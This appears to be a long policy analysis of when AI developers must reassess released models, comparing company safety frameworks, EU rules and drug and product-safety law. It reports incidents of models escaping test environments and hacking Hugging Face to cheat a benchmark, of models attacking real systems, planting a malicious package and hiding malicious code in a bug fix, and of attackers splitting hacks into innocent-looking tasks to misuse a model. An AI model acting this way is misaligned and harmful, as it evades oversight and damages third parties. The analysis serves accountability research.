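Under the doctrine of *constructive knowledge*, the law treats a company as knowing what a reasonably careful company in its position would have known. The developer knew about the scaffold, had seen how well it worked and could have tested the March model cheaply. A court applying this standard might well conclude that the developer should have known what such a test would show.

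Under a *duty to inquire*, the company must look for new information, either at set times or when it sees a warning sign. It breaks the duty by failing to test the March model, even if a test would have shown nothing alarming.

Courts sometimes also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a company is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer that failed to run a test would rarely meet that standard, but one that told its staff not to test old models because of what the tests might show could come much closer.

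Words such as "learn", "find" and "determine" most naturally refer to actual knowledge. "Reasonable grounds" is closer to constructive knowledge, but it mainly concerns how a company interprets the evidence it has. The developer in the example could argue that the scaffold's success with the new model did not give it reasonable grounds to doubt its finding about the March model. A duty to inquire would settle the matter by requiring the developer to run the test. The EU's code of practice comes closest to imposing such a duty, through its requirements on monitoring and on evaluations throughout a model's life.

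Somebody also has to apply these legal concepts. A regulator or court can decide what a company should have known, but under a voluntary policy the company's senior staff decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on, usually with wide discretion.

### Why a duty without a search rewards not looking

A developer that must act only on what it knows has a reason not to find out. Let *t* be the cost of testing an old model, *q* the probability that the test shows it to be above a threshold, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, lost sales and embarrassment that would follow. Then:

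expected cost of testing = t + q × C

Suppose a test costs $3,550, which is what a run of AISI's hacking tasks might cost. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the test has a 5% chance of showing that the model is above the threshold, and that acting on that result would cost $5 million. The expected cost of testing is then $3,550 plus 5% of $5 million, or $253,550. The test is only 1.4% of that total, so making tests cheaper would hardly change the developer's incentive to test.

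Harsher consequences for discovering a dangerous capability strengthen the incentive to avoid retesting. A company that considered only its costs would have had more reason to avoid it under Anthropic's 2023 clause, which required an automatic halt to new sales, than under today's policy, which does not.

The calculation leaves out the reasons a developer has to look. If an attacker finds the capability first, the harm to other people and to the company could cost far more than $5 million. Outside researchers may publish the result anyway, and a developer's own staff often want to know. There is no evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has avoided testing an old model for fear of the result. Some kinds of searching are expensive enough that a company could decline them for that reason alone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*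 that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%.

A duty to inquire would weaken a developer's incentive to avoid testing, because skipping the test would itself be a breach. Constructive knowledge would also weaken that incentive, if someone could enforce it. US rules on drugs and consumer products use versions of both. These rules do not bind AI developers, but they address the same problem, which is that a maker's understanding of a product can change after release even if the product does not.

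### Newly acquired information about a drug

Under US law, a drug company normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a drug's label, but it can strengthen a warning without waiting for approval if it has "newly acquired information". An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 314.3, defines this as data, analyses or other information that the company has not already submitted to the agency. The information can come from new clinical studies, reports of side effects or new analyses of old data, and it must reveal risks of a different type, or of greater severity or frequency, than those in the company's earlier submissions.

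The Supreme Court relied on this definition in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine developed gangrene and lost a forearm after she was injected with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a method that risked the drug entering an artery. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable under state law for an inadequate warning because the FDA had approved the label.

The Court ruled against Wyeth by six votes to three. It pointed out that later developments can change what existing data mean, so the rule covers new analyses as well as new data. In at least 20 earlier cases, a Phenergan injection had led to gangrene and an amputation. The Court reasoned that Wyeth could have analysed these cases as they accumulated and added a stronger warning. It also held that a manufacturer is responsible for its label for as long as the drug is on the market.

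If AI models were drugs, the results of improved elicitation would fit this definition well. Suppose a developer retests an old model with a new scaffold and finds that it can break into networks that it could not break into before. That finding would be new data showing a more severe risk. It would count even though the model had not changed, because drugs do not normally change after approval either, and the definition compares new data with what the company previously told the regulator. Google's test for later versions instead compares a model with an earlier version of it.

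Including new analyses would matter too. Suppose the developer kept the transcripts of its original tests. A year later, a researcher rereads them and sees that the model had found the right approach to most of the tasks it failed, but ran out of tokens before finishing. Without running the model again, the researcher has found a greater risk than the original scores showed. The drug definition would cover this finding. Under Google's alert thresholds, the finding might make no difference unless somebody treated it as evidence that the model had reached one.

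A paper showing that a scaffold improves other companies' models would be a harder case. It might count as "other information", but the developer could argue that the paper did not yet reveal anything about its own model.

The definition mainly allows a company to change a label quickly. The duty to act comes from other rules. Under 21 CFR 201.57, a company must add a warning about a clinically significant hazard as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes it, even if nobody has proved the link. Under 21 CFR 314.80, it must promptly review reports of side effects from any source, including the scientific literature, and report to the FDA within 15 calendar days any that are both serious and unexpected.

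The definition applies to AI better than the remedy does. Warning labels work for drugs because doctors and patients want to avoid the harm. A warning that a model can help make a pathogen would not stop a customer who wanted to make one, and might attract such customers. AI developers would need to respond with safeguards.

### What a product maker should have known

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's reporting rules, 16 CFR 1115, deal more directly with companies that prefer not to know. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the Commission when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. It must also report breaches of certain safety standards.

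The Commission treats a company as knowing what a reasonable person in its position would know, including what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. A company that doesn't investigate a serious complaint can therefore be late in reporting a danger it never confirmed.

The rules also set out how long each step should take:

1. Information counts as received once it reaches an employee who can reasonably be expected to see its significance. It should normally reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting within 5 days.
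2. If it is unclear whether the company must report, an investigation should take no more than 10 days, unless the company can show that it reasonably needs longer.
3. The company must report within 24 hours of having enough information.

Weekends and holidays do not count, so the usual maximum is:

5 + 10 + 1 = 16 working days

Under the rules, companies also should not wait for complete or accurate estimates of the risk before reporting. A company can report a product while denying that it is dangerous, so reporting early has fewer drawbacks. An AI developer could similarly reopen a determination without conceding that the original one was wrong.

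Suppose these rules applied to a chatbot, and a researcher emailed the developer a detailed demonstration that an old model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The time limits would start when the email reached someone able to understand it, perhaps on the team that handles jailbreaks. Even if that person patched the filter, the developer would still have to investigate. If it didn't, the Commission would treat it as knowing what a reasonable investigation would have shown.

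The rules would be less effective if nobody had connected a new scaffold with the old model. Companies should study information such as reports from independent testing laboratories, but the rules are mainly about following up information they have received. They don't clearly require a manufacturer to retest every old product whenever testing methods improve. A developer that had received no complaints about a model could argue that it had nothing to investigate, although its own success with the scaffold on a newer model would weaken that argument.

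A capability also might not count as a defect. The rules give the example of a knife, whose blade can seriously injure someone but is not defective, because a knife has to be sharp to be useful. A model's ability to find flaws in software is similar, since defenders need it as much as attackers do. A developer might still have to report that ability as an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Detailed help with making a pathogen would be harder to defend as a useful feature, at least in a model available to the general public.

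## How would each policy handle the same finding?

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each released the same model on January 10 under their current policies. The model and the events described here are invented. Before release, the model solved 35 of the developer's 100 hacking tasks. A score of 50 would have prompted closer study. The developer judged the model too weak at hacking to be dangerous, released it with light safeguards and has not changed it since. The developer then receives three findings.

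- **Case 1.** On April 15, an outside evaluator tells the developer that the model solves 58 of the tasks when it has ten times as much computation for each one.
- **Case 2.** On May 12, some programmers publish a free scaffold and report that the model solves 61 of the tasks with it.
- **Case 3.** On June 9, a security firm reports that the model broke into a client's well-defended network and copied protected files after a single instruction. The client had agreed to the attack. The firm sends logs but has no test that others could repeat.

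A score of 50 is a warning mark, which OpenAI would call an indicative threshold and Google would call an alert threshold. A model that passes this mark may still be below the capability threshold.

Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, so in each case we also apply its policy to a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons, using the same scores. The deadlines also depend on when Anthropic last published a Risk Report. We assume it chose a coverage date of April 14, the day before the first finding, and published the report on May 14, which makes the next one due by November 14.

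### Case 1: ten times the computation

Luck would usually move a score on 100 tasks by less than ten points in either direction, so a gain of 23 is probably real. If success rises with the logarithm of computation, as in AISI's tests, each doubling adds:

(58 − 35) / log₂(10) ≈ 6.9 points

The model would have reached 50 with only about 4.5 times the original computation, which plenty of customers could afford.

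If the evaluator had sent the score in December, OpenAI would have had to address it before the release. Section 3.3 of its Preparedness Framework requires a Capabilities Report with the test results and any noteworthy observations that affect how to read them. The Safety Advisory Group could hardly have approved the model based on its low scores. If the score arrives in April, after the release, no clause requires a new report. Section 3.1 commits OpenAI to reassessing its tests "as needed", and the company may also order a deep dive or restrict the model, but the framework sets no deadline for any of this. OpenAI also doesn't have to publish the finding, because its promise to publish results applies to major deployments, so the January score could stay online uncorrected.

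OpenAI might have to do more if the evaluator got the extra computation by choosing a setting that OpenAI already sold in January. Under section 3.1, OpenAI's tests are meant to use the model's most capable settings, so the original test would arguably have fallen short of the policy. OpenAI promises to investigate potential noncompliance and correct what it confirms, and the obvious correction would be a retest. The argument is weaker if the evaluator wrote special software to keep the model working for longer.

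If Google accepted the score, section 1.3.3 would require it to assess how close the model was to the critical level for cyberattacks. But Google may set aside an outside evaluation or repeat the test first. If it judged that the model was still far from the critical level, it could also raise the warning mark from 50 to, say, 65. The policy sets no deadline for these steps and does not require Google to publish the result.

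In all three cases, Anthropic has no determination under its voluntary policy for evidence about hacking to reopen. The company may still discuss the evidence in a Risk Report, and would have reason to, since a model that is better at breaking into systems may also be better at sabotage, which one of the four thresholds covers.

In the biology version, section 3.3 requires Anthropic to reassess the model's risks in its next Risk Report and discuss whether the model has crossed the threshold. The May 14 report could still give the score of 35 and omit the 58, even though the evaluator's message would be a month old by then. Anthropic would have until November 14 to address the higher score, 213 days after learning of it. The public would then see the discussion, though Anthropic may redact details that somebody could exploit. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it promises to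 share the full report with at least 200 employees.

The EU's code of practice would change the answer for all three companies if they sold the model in Europe, because it would make a new risk assessment mandatory. Each company accepted the risk because it thought the model was too weak at hacking, and the new score materially undermines that reason. A developer that took five weeks over the assessment would send the update to the AI Office by about May 20. If the model was still among the company's most capable, a regular six-monthly update would be due by July 10 anyway, unless an exception applied.

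The AI Office would get the full update, but the public might learn more from the evaluator. If the evaluator had access under the Code, the developer could normally delay publication only until about May 27.

### Case 2: a free scaffold

Nobody has written to the developer this time, so it has to notice the scaffold and connect it with a model it released four months earlier.

OpenAI would probably notice the finding, because it monitors new elicitation techniques, but its policy doesn't require it to test the January model again. The January test was meant to use the best scaffolds available at the time. The new scaffold did not exist yet, so leaving it out did not breach section 3.1.

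Even if the Safety Advisory Group ruled that the scaffold had brought the model back under section 3.2, OpenAI would have to set its own deadline for the tests. Section 3.3 requires them "prior to deployment", and customers have been using this model since January.

Google's rule is the same as in Case 1, but the evidence is easier to doubt. The result of 61 comes from people who want their scaffold to look good, and they may have tuned it on the same tasks. Google would sensibly want its own result before treating the model as having reached the alert threshold, but it has not promised to get one.

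In the biology version of this case, Anthropic again has until November 14 to reassess the model's risks, and it does not have to test the model with the scaffold.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice puts more pressure on the developer to look for dangerous capabilities, because it requires the developer to keep monitoring the model. If OpenAI found the scaffold on June 1 and took five weeks to complete the update, it would finish on July 6, just before the six-monthly update was due.

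The order matters because the Frontier Governance Framework contains an exception. If OpenAI planned to release a more capable model on August 1, it could skip the July 10 update because the release would be less than a month away. But it would probably still have to act on anything it already knew, including the scaffold if an employee had found and reported it in June.

In the meantime, anyone could read both the 61 on the scaffold's web page and the 35 in the developer's original report. None of the three voluntary policies requires the developer to annotate the older number.

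### Case 3: a customer's logs

The security firm's report is more direct evidence of the danger than either test score, because the 100 tasks were only a proxy for a real operation. OpenAI defines its High level for hacking partly as the ability to automate whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", and the logs record such an operation.

The difficulty is checking the report. The logs may leave out a person who helped at a crucial moment, and the client has probably repaired its network since. Suppose the developer builds a similar network and tries again, and suppose the model really succeeds on 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten of them produce even one success is:

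1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The developer would need about 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence against the firm's finding, although a busy team might stop investigating after them.

If a filter or monitor should have stopped the attack, section 4.2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to check the report and review the safeguard. But this model is below High and might have neither. OpenAI may reopen the capability determination but does not have to.

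Under the governance framework, the report would get an initial review, because OpenAI has procedures for deciding whether a user-reported event is a safety incident. Since the client agreed to the attack and nobody was harmed, staff could reasonably decide that it was not an incident. They could then end the review without asking what the attack revealed about the model, and they would still have followed the procedure.

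OpenAI treats doubtful alarms in its own research more strictly than doubtful customer reports about released models. In August, it described monitoring that pages its safety, security and research teams about likely violations of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI sets no comparable deadline for customer reports and does not treat doubt about them as a reason for caution.

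Google could treat the logs as reaching an alert threshold, which would require the same assessment as in Case 1. But without a number to compare with 50, Google has much more discretion to decide that they did not reach it. It also has no duty to tell the customer or the public what it concluded.

In the biology version, suppose the customer's logs show the model guiding a novice through growing a harmless stand-in for a pathogen. Anthropic would probably examine any jailbreak quickly, but it could wait until the November 14 report, 158 days after the customer wrote, to reassess the model's risks.

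Under the EU Code, detailed logs could give a developer reasonable grounds to doubt its assessment even without a repeatable test. The developer can also compare the logs with records from its own servers, which ran the model. Five weeks from June 9 is July 14, so the regular update on July 10 might come first.

If the attacker had been a criminal who used the ability to do harm, the authorities would learn of it a month sooner. Counting from June 9, the developer would have to report the incident by June 14, or by June 11 if the model had led to what the law firm BCLP describes as "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

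### If the developer ships the scaffold itself

Now suppose the developer builds the scaffold from Case 2 into its own product, which it plans to launch on September 1.

This makes an optional reassessment mandatory for OpenAI. The scaffold is now a significant new feature under section 3.2, and after a jump from 35 to 61, OpenAI could hardly argue that the old Capabilities Report still applied. It would have to test the model with the scaffold before September 1 and give the Safety Advisory Group a new report. If the group placed the model at High, adequate safeguards would have to be ready before the launch. If OpenAI counted the launch as a major deployment, it would also have to publish information about the tests and its reasons for going ahead.

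By September 1, customers will have had access to the same model and scaffold for 112 days. The new report would cover the product, but OpenAI could hardly put strong safeguards on the product and not on the model itself, when anyone can download the free scaffold and use it with the model.

Google's policy doesn't require another critical capability assessment if Google launches the scaffold alone, although the alert threshold still applies to any score that Google accepts. If Google also gave the model a little extra training to work better with the scaffold, the result would be a subsequent version, and Google would have to apply the two-part test before launch. A 26-point gain on the hacking tasks would very likely meet both conditions, so Google could have to do another assessment even if the training added only two of those points and the scaffold added the rest.

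Anthropic's policy requires an analysis between Risk Reports when the company deploys a significantly more capable model. A product built around an old model does not clearly count, even in the biology version, so Anthropic would probably not have to discuss it until the next scheduled report.

Under the EU Code, the developer would have to finish a new assessment before September 1 if the launch counted as a change to the model.

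### If the weights are public

Suppose instead that the developer had published the model's weights on January 10. The rules on whether to reopen the determination after the same three findings would be much the same, but reopening it would achieve far less. The developer could not add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model, because everyone who had downloaded it would still have a copy. In practice, the EU Code's requirement to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary would only mean removing the download from the developer's own site.

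After a new determination, the developer could still warn the companies and governments most likely to be attacked, and leave a wider safety margin when judging its next model. If it also sold access to the model on its own servers, it could add safeguards there, although a serious attacker would use a downloaded copy instead.

The developer would also have less evidence. In Case 3 it would have no server records to compare with the firm's logs, and it would never see most misuse. But outsiders could do more to the model. If they improved its score by 40%, as Wei and colleagues did with another open model, it would rise from 35 to 49 even without the extra computation or the scaffold.

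A determination about public weights therefore has to hold for as long as people keep copies. If better methods added two points a month to the score, the model would pass the warning mark of 50 after seven and a half months, in late August. A company that ran the model on its own servers could respond then, if it was still testing, but one that had released the weights publicly would have needed to foresee the problem in January.

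The policies reflect this only in part. OpenAI expects its testers to allow for fine-tuning before it releases weights. Google acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards. Yet it may forgo the recommended security level, even for a model at a critical level, if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. It would still have to find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, which is difficult when users can remove the safeguards. For its biological threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that stolen weights would not significantly increase the risk of catastrophe. A developer that published a model above the threshold would have trouble making that argument, because anyone could get the weights without stealing them.

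A finding about one company's public model can also affect another company's safeguards. Under section 4.3 of its framework, OpenAI could require weaker safeguards for its own models if it rigorously confirmed that a rival had released a High model without comparable protection. It would have to judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The discovery that a rival's old public model had been at High all along could therefore lead OpenAI to loosen its own safeguards, and its announcement of that change might be the most visible result of the discovery.

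### The three cases compared

In the table, "required" means a clause obliges the developer to act, "permitted" means the developer may reassess the model but need not, and "not addressed" means the policy has no relevant threshold or rule. Unless otherwise noted, the entries refer to a new assessment of the model's capabilities or risks. The entries for Cases 1 to 3 also apply if the weights are public.

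| Policy | Case 1: more computation | Case 2: free scaffold | Case 3: customer's logs | Developer ships the scaffold | Latest date for Cases 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking test | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | None |
| Anthropic, biology test | Required in the next Risk Report | Required in the next Risk Report; a test with the scaffold is permitted | Required in the next Risk Report | Required in the next Risk Report; an earlier analysis is permitted | November 14 |
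| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted; a safeguards review is required if safeguards failed | Required before launch, if the old report no longer applies | None |
| Google | Required if Google accepts that the score reaches the alert threshold | Required on the same condition | Permitted; required if Google decides that the logs reach the alert threshold | Permitted; required if the alert threshold is reached or a retrained version meets the two-part test | None |
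| EU Code, for models sold in Europe | Required | Required once the developer knows of the scaffold's effect | Required if the logs give reasonable grounds | Required if the product materially changes the risk | "Reasonable" time; July 10 for the most capable models, with exceptions |

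## What have the companies done when such evidence appeared?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of several events in which a released model did more, or behaved worse, than its developer expected. They mostly responded by strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic also raised two of its published risk ratings for models already on sale, but not because it had found a model more capable than its tests suggested.

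A company can respond to such an event in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- It can add safeguards, for example by banning accounts or retraining a filter, without changing its view of what the model can do.
- It can make a new determination for its next model, using what it has learned from the current one.
- It can make a new determination for the released model. Only this reopens the original judgement.

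### An espionage campaign run with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies, and it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group connected Claude to ordinary open-source hacking tools and divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

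Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting into the network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful.

The campaign involved both new scaffolding and user discovery. Because the targets were real, it was better evidence of Claude's usefulness to attackers than a benchmark score. However, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic wrote that it had expected these capabilities to keep developing, but that the speed of the change stood out.

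Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. It then improved its filters for hacking and began to develop early detection of autonomous attacks. It did not cite any clause of its Responsible Scaling Policy or report a new assessment of Claude's abilities. The policy had no hacking threshold, so Anthropic had no earlier determination to revisit. Under OpenAI's policy, the same evidence would have raised the question of whether the model should be classified as High.

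Anthropic has since tried to measure how much Claude helps attackers. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, examines how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of an attack, which is close to what a hacking threshold would describe.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of complex cyberattacks, and had made them less likely to refuse to hack. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), one was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's latest public model, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the benchmark.

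OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking, and the break-in gave it some reason to ask whether the model belonged at Critical, which covers models that can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". But the incident alone doesn't show that the High rating was wrong, because the unreleased model may have done the hardest parts and Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target.

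OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. On August 7, it wrote that it had evaluated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and assessed them at High rather than Critical. It gave no date for that assessment, so it may have reviewed Sol after the break-in or simply repeated the determination it made before release. OpenAI also ran Sol on the browser test it had built for Astra, and Sol's much lower score is some evidence that High was still the right level.

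OpenAI published the findings of its full investigation on August 26, 36 days after the disclosure, and two independent research firms published reports the same day, according to Forlini (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists remedies including tighter network security, monitoring of models' written reasoning, more alignment training, and a central process for responding to incidents. All are safeguards or changes to how OpenAI trains and tests its models.

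Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. According to a letter from Representative Greg Casar to Anthropic, one OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but nobody escalated the finding. OpenAI later quarantined the unreleased model at the centre of the incident.

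### Astra, judged within days

OpenAI acted much faster with Astra. Tests over a few days showed large advances in programming and hacking. On August 6 the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and it told the public the next day.

Before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. OpenAI made its final finding of Critical within four weeks, before the model's release.

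OpenAI's determination about Astra came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, but it was a new determination for the next model, not a reassessment prompted by that incident. It rested on Astra's own test results, and OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the break-in.

OpenAI's speed in judging Astra is weak evidence of how it would treat a similar finding about a model already on sale. OpenAI was already testing Astra to make a determination, so staff were waiting for the results, and the policy specified what to do if they were alarming. A released model such as GPT-5.6 Sol has no pending determination that new evidence could inform. Restricting it would also disrupt customers, whereas restricting Astra mainly delayed OpenAI's own work.

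### Claude models that attacked real systems during tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

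In each case, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside testing partner's system was connected to the internet by mistake. The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Mythos 5 is available only to selected partners, but it has the same weights as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public with stronger filters.

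In the most alarming incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems.

Anthropic took a day to find evidence that had been in its records for months, and perhaps nobody would have looked for it without OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't noticed the attacks either. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious.

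The incidents mainly showed what Claude tends to do. They revealed little about how well it can hack, because the models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' values. In September, it revised that explanation, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

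Anthropic then built a simulated version of the hacking exercise and used it to retest released models. It measured how often each of eight models took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malware or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. The other seven ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 39% for Claude Opus 4.8, with the older Opus 4.6 at 21%. The exact rates are uncertain, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that misbehaved seemed to believe at least part of the situation was fake.

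Still, Anthropic had run a new test on older models that it had not changed. Its policy doesn't require this for capabilities, and these tests didn't measure capabilities. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic used simple exploits to test the models' willingness to attack rather than their skill. But it could test the same models' skill in much the same way by giving them a better hacking scaffold.

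Anthropic also reconsidered a choice it had made before releasing Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model and chosen the one that employees found more usable, although that version had missed some of the alignment training and scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out this training was a mistake. Its policy does not require it to review such decisions after a model is released.

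Anthropic's practical changes were all safeguards. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused its hacking tests until it had a monitor that could stop a model from probing or escaping its test environment. It also asked outside testers to isolate their systems, check them before each evaluation, and tell models exactly which targets are allowed.

### A higher risk rating three weeks later

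On August 14, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, 21 days after finding the three incidents. In it, the company raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

It also came ten days after AISI reported an incident from its own tests, which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, identifies as the main reason for the higher rating. AISI had deliberately given several models internet access and removed their normal safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real targets without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then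 used a second account to approve the change.

The higher rating came closer than any of these other events to reopening a determination. It applied to released models that had not changed, and Anthropic acted sooner than its policy required. The report's coverage date was July 15, eight days before the company started searching its records, so Anthropic could have left the incidents for its next report, due by February 14, 2027.

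However, Anthropic changed a risk rating, not a capability determination, and did not announce that any model was more capable than it had thought. The rating depends on what the models can do, what they tend to do, and how likely the company is to catch them misbehaving. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's detailed arguments still pointed to "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain.

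In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again rated the alignment risk as low rather than very low and cited the August report. This was a new judgement about the next model, based partly on evidence about the previous one.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

In the same Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a failure in its safeguards against biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who rated Claude's answers used the model without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also lowered the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

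About 50,000 people had access to Claude in this way, and only the contracting firms had vetted them, according to the commentary on the August report. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts it still had. Sonnet 5 flagged 62 transcripts, not counting deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse.

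When Anthropic made its February assessment, it did not know that the filters were off for these users. After learning this, it raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low". Neither the models' abilities nor Anthropic's view of them had changed.

Version 3.4 of the policy gave Anthropic a specific reason to revisit that assessment. Section 3.3 requires Anthropic to discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what it described in its previous report, and what those cases mean for the overall risk. The policy doesn't require a similar discussion when Anthropic learns that a model's capabilities differed from what it described.

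The table sets these four events beside the Astra determination. After each of the four, the company changed its safeguards.

| Event | Judgement in force | Part of the policy involved | Time taken | Judgement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | None, because there was no hacking threshold | None cited | 10 days to investigate | None reported |
| Hugging Face break-in | GPT-5.6 Sol at High | Hacking thresholds | 17 days from disclosure to OpenAI's statement about Sol | High, with no date given for the assessment |
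| Claude's break-ins during tests | Misalignment risk "very low" | Scheduled Risk Report | 21 days from discovery | "Low", including for released models |
| Missing filters for contractors | February rating for known weapons | Scheduled Risk Report | About four months after the filters were back on | February rating raised |
| Astra's test results, before release | None yet | Hacking thresholds | A few days | Critical not ruled out, then Critical |

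### Did the companies look again at older models?

When a new model crosses a threshold, its developer has a good reason to look again at similar older ones.

OpenAI faced this question after it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking, and the public dispute that followed was about the new model's safeguards. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without misalignment safeguards that its policy required. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the policy, but also called its wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

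Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether OpenAI also retested the models that came before GPT-5.3-Codex, because it promises to publish test results only for major deployments. OpenAI could have retested an older model, confirmed that the model was below High, and published nothing. The lack of an announcement is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI did not retest them. It is slightly better evidence that OpenAI did not move an older model up to High, since customers would probably have noticed the new restrictions.

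Anthropic faced a similar question in May 2025, when it first used its ASL-3 safeguards, and has since published broader assessments of its released models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed as of that summer. It concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible future obligations under its policy, so neither a new discovery nor a release had triggered it. The report also concerned misalignment, whereas the ASL-3 safeguards are mainly meant to prevent theft of model weights and misuse for weapons. It therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic had reassessed how much its older models could help someone make a biological weapon.

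In February 2026 Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy, with an appendix that lists every Claude model by release date. For automated research, the report covered older models by extending its argument about the strongest one. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". This saves work, but any flaw in the argument about Opus 4.6 also weakens the case for every older model. METR concluded that the Risk Report did not adequately support this finding and had significant concerns about how Anthropic had interpreted its results.

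By August Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from automated research to "low", and it was less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. The August report also covered more capable models, including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, so the higher rating doesn't show whether Anthropic had changed its mind about Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's self-review of October 2024 is still the clearest public case of a company finding a problem with its own elicitation. Anthropic wrote that its internal Capability Report disclosed the gaps in its tests, but it did not mention rerunning the tests with the missing techniques. It may have rerun them without announcing it, particularly if the results were unremarkable.

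## Is a duty to reopen better than a safety buffer and scheduled reviews?

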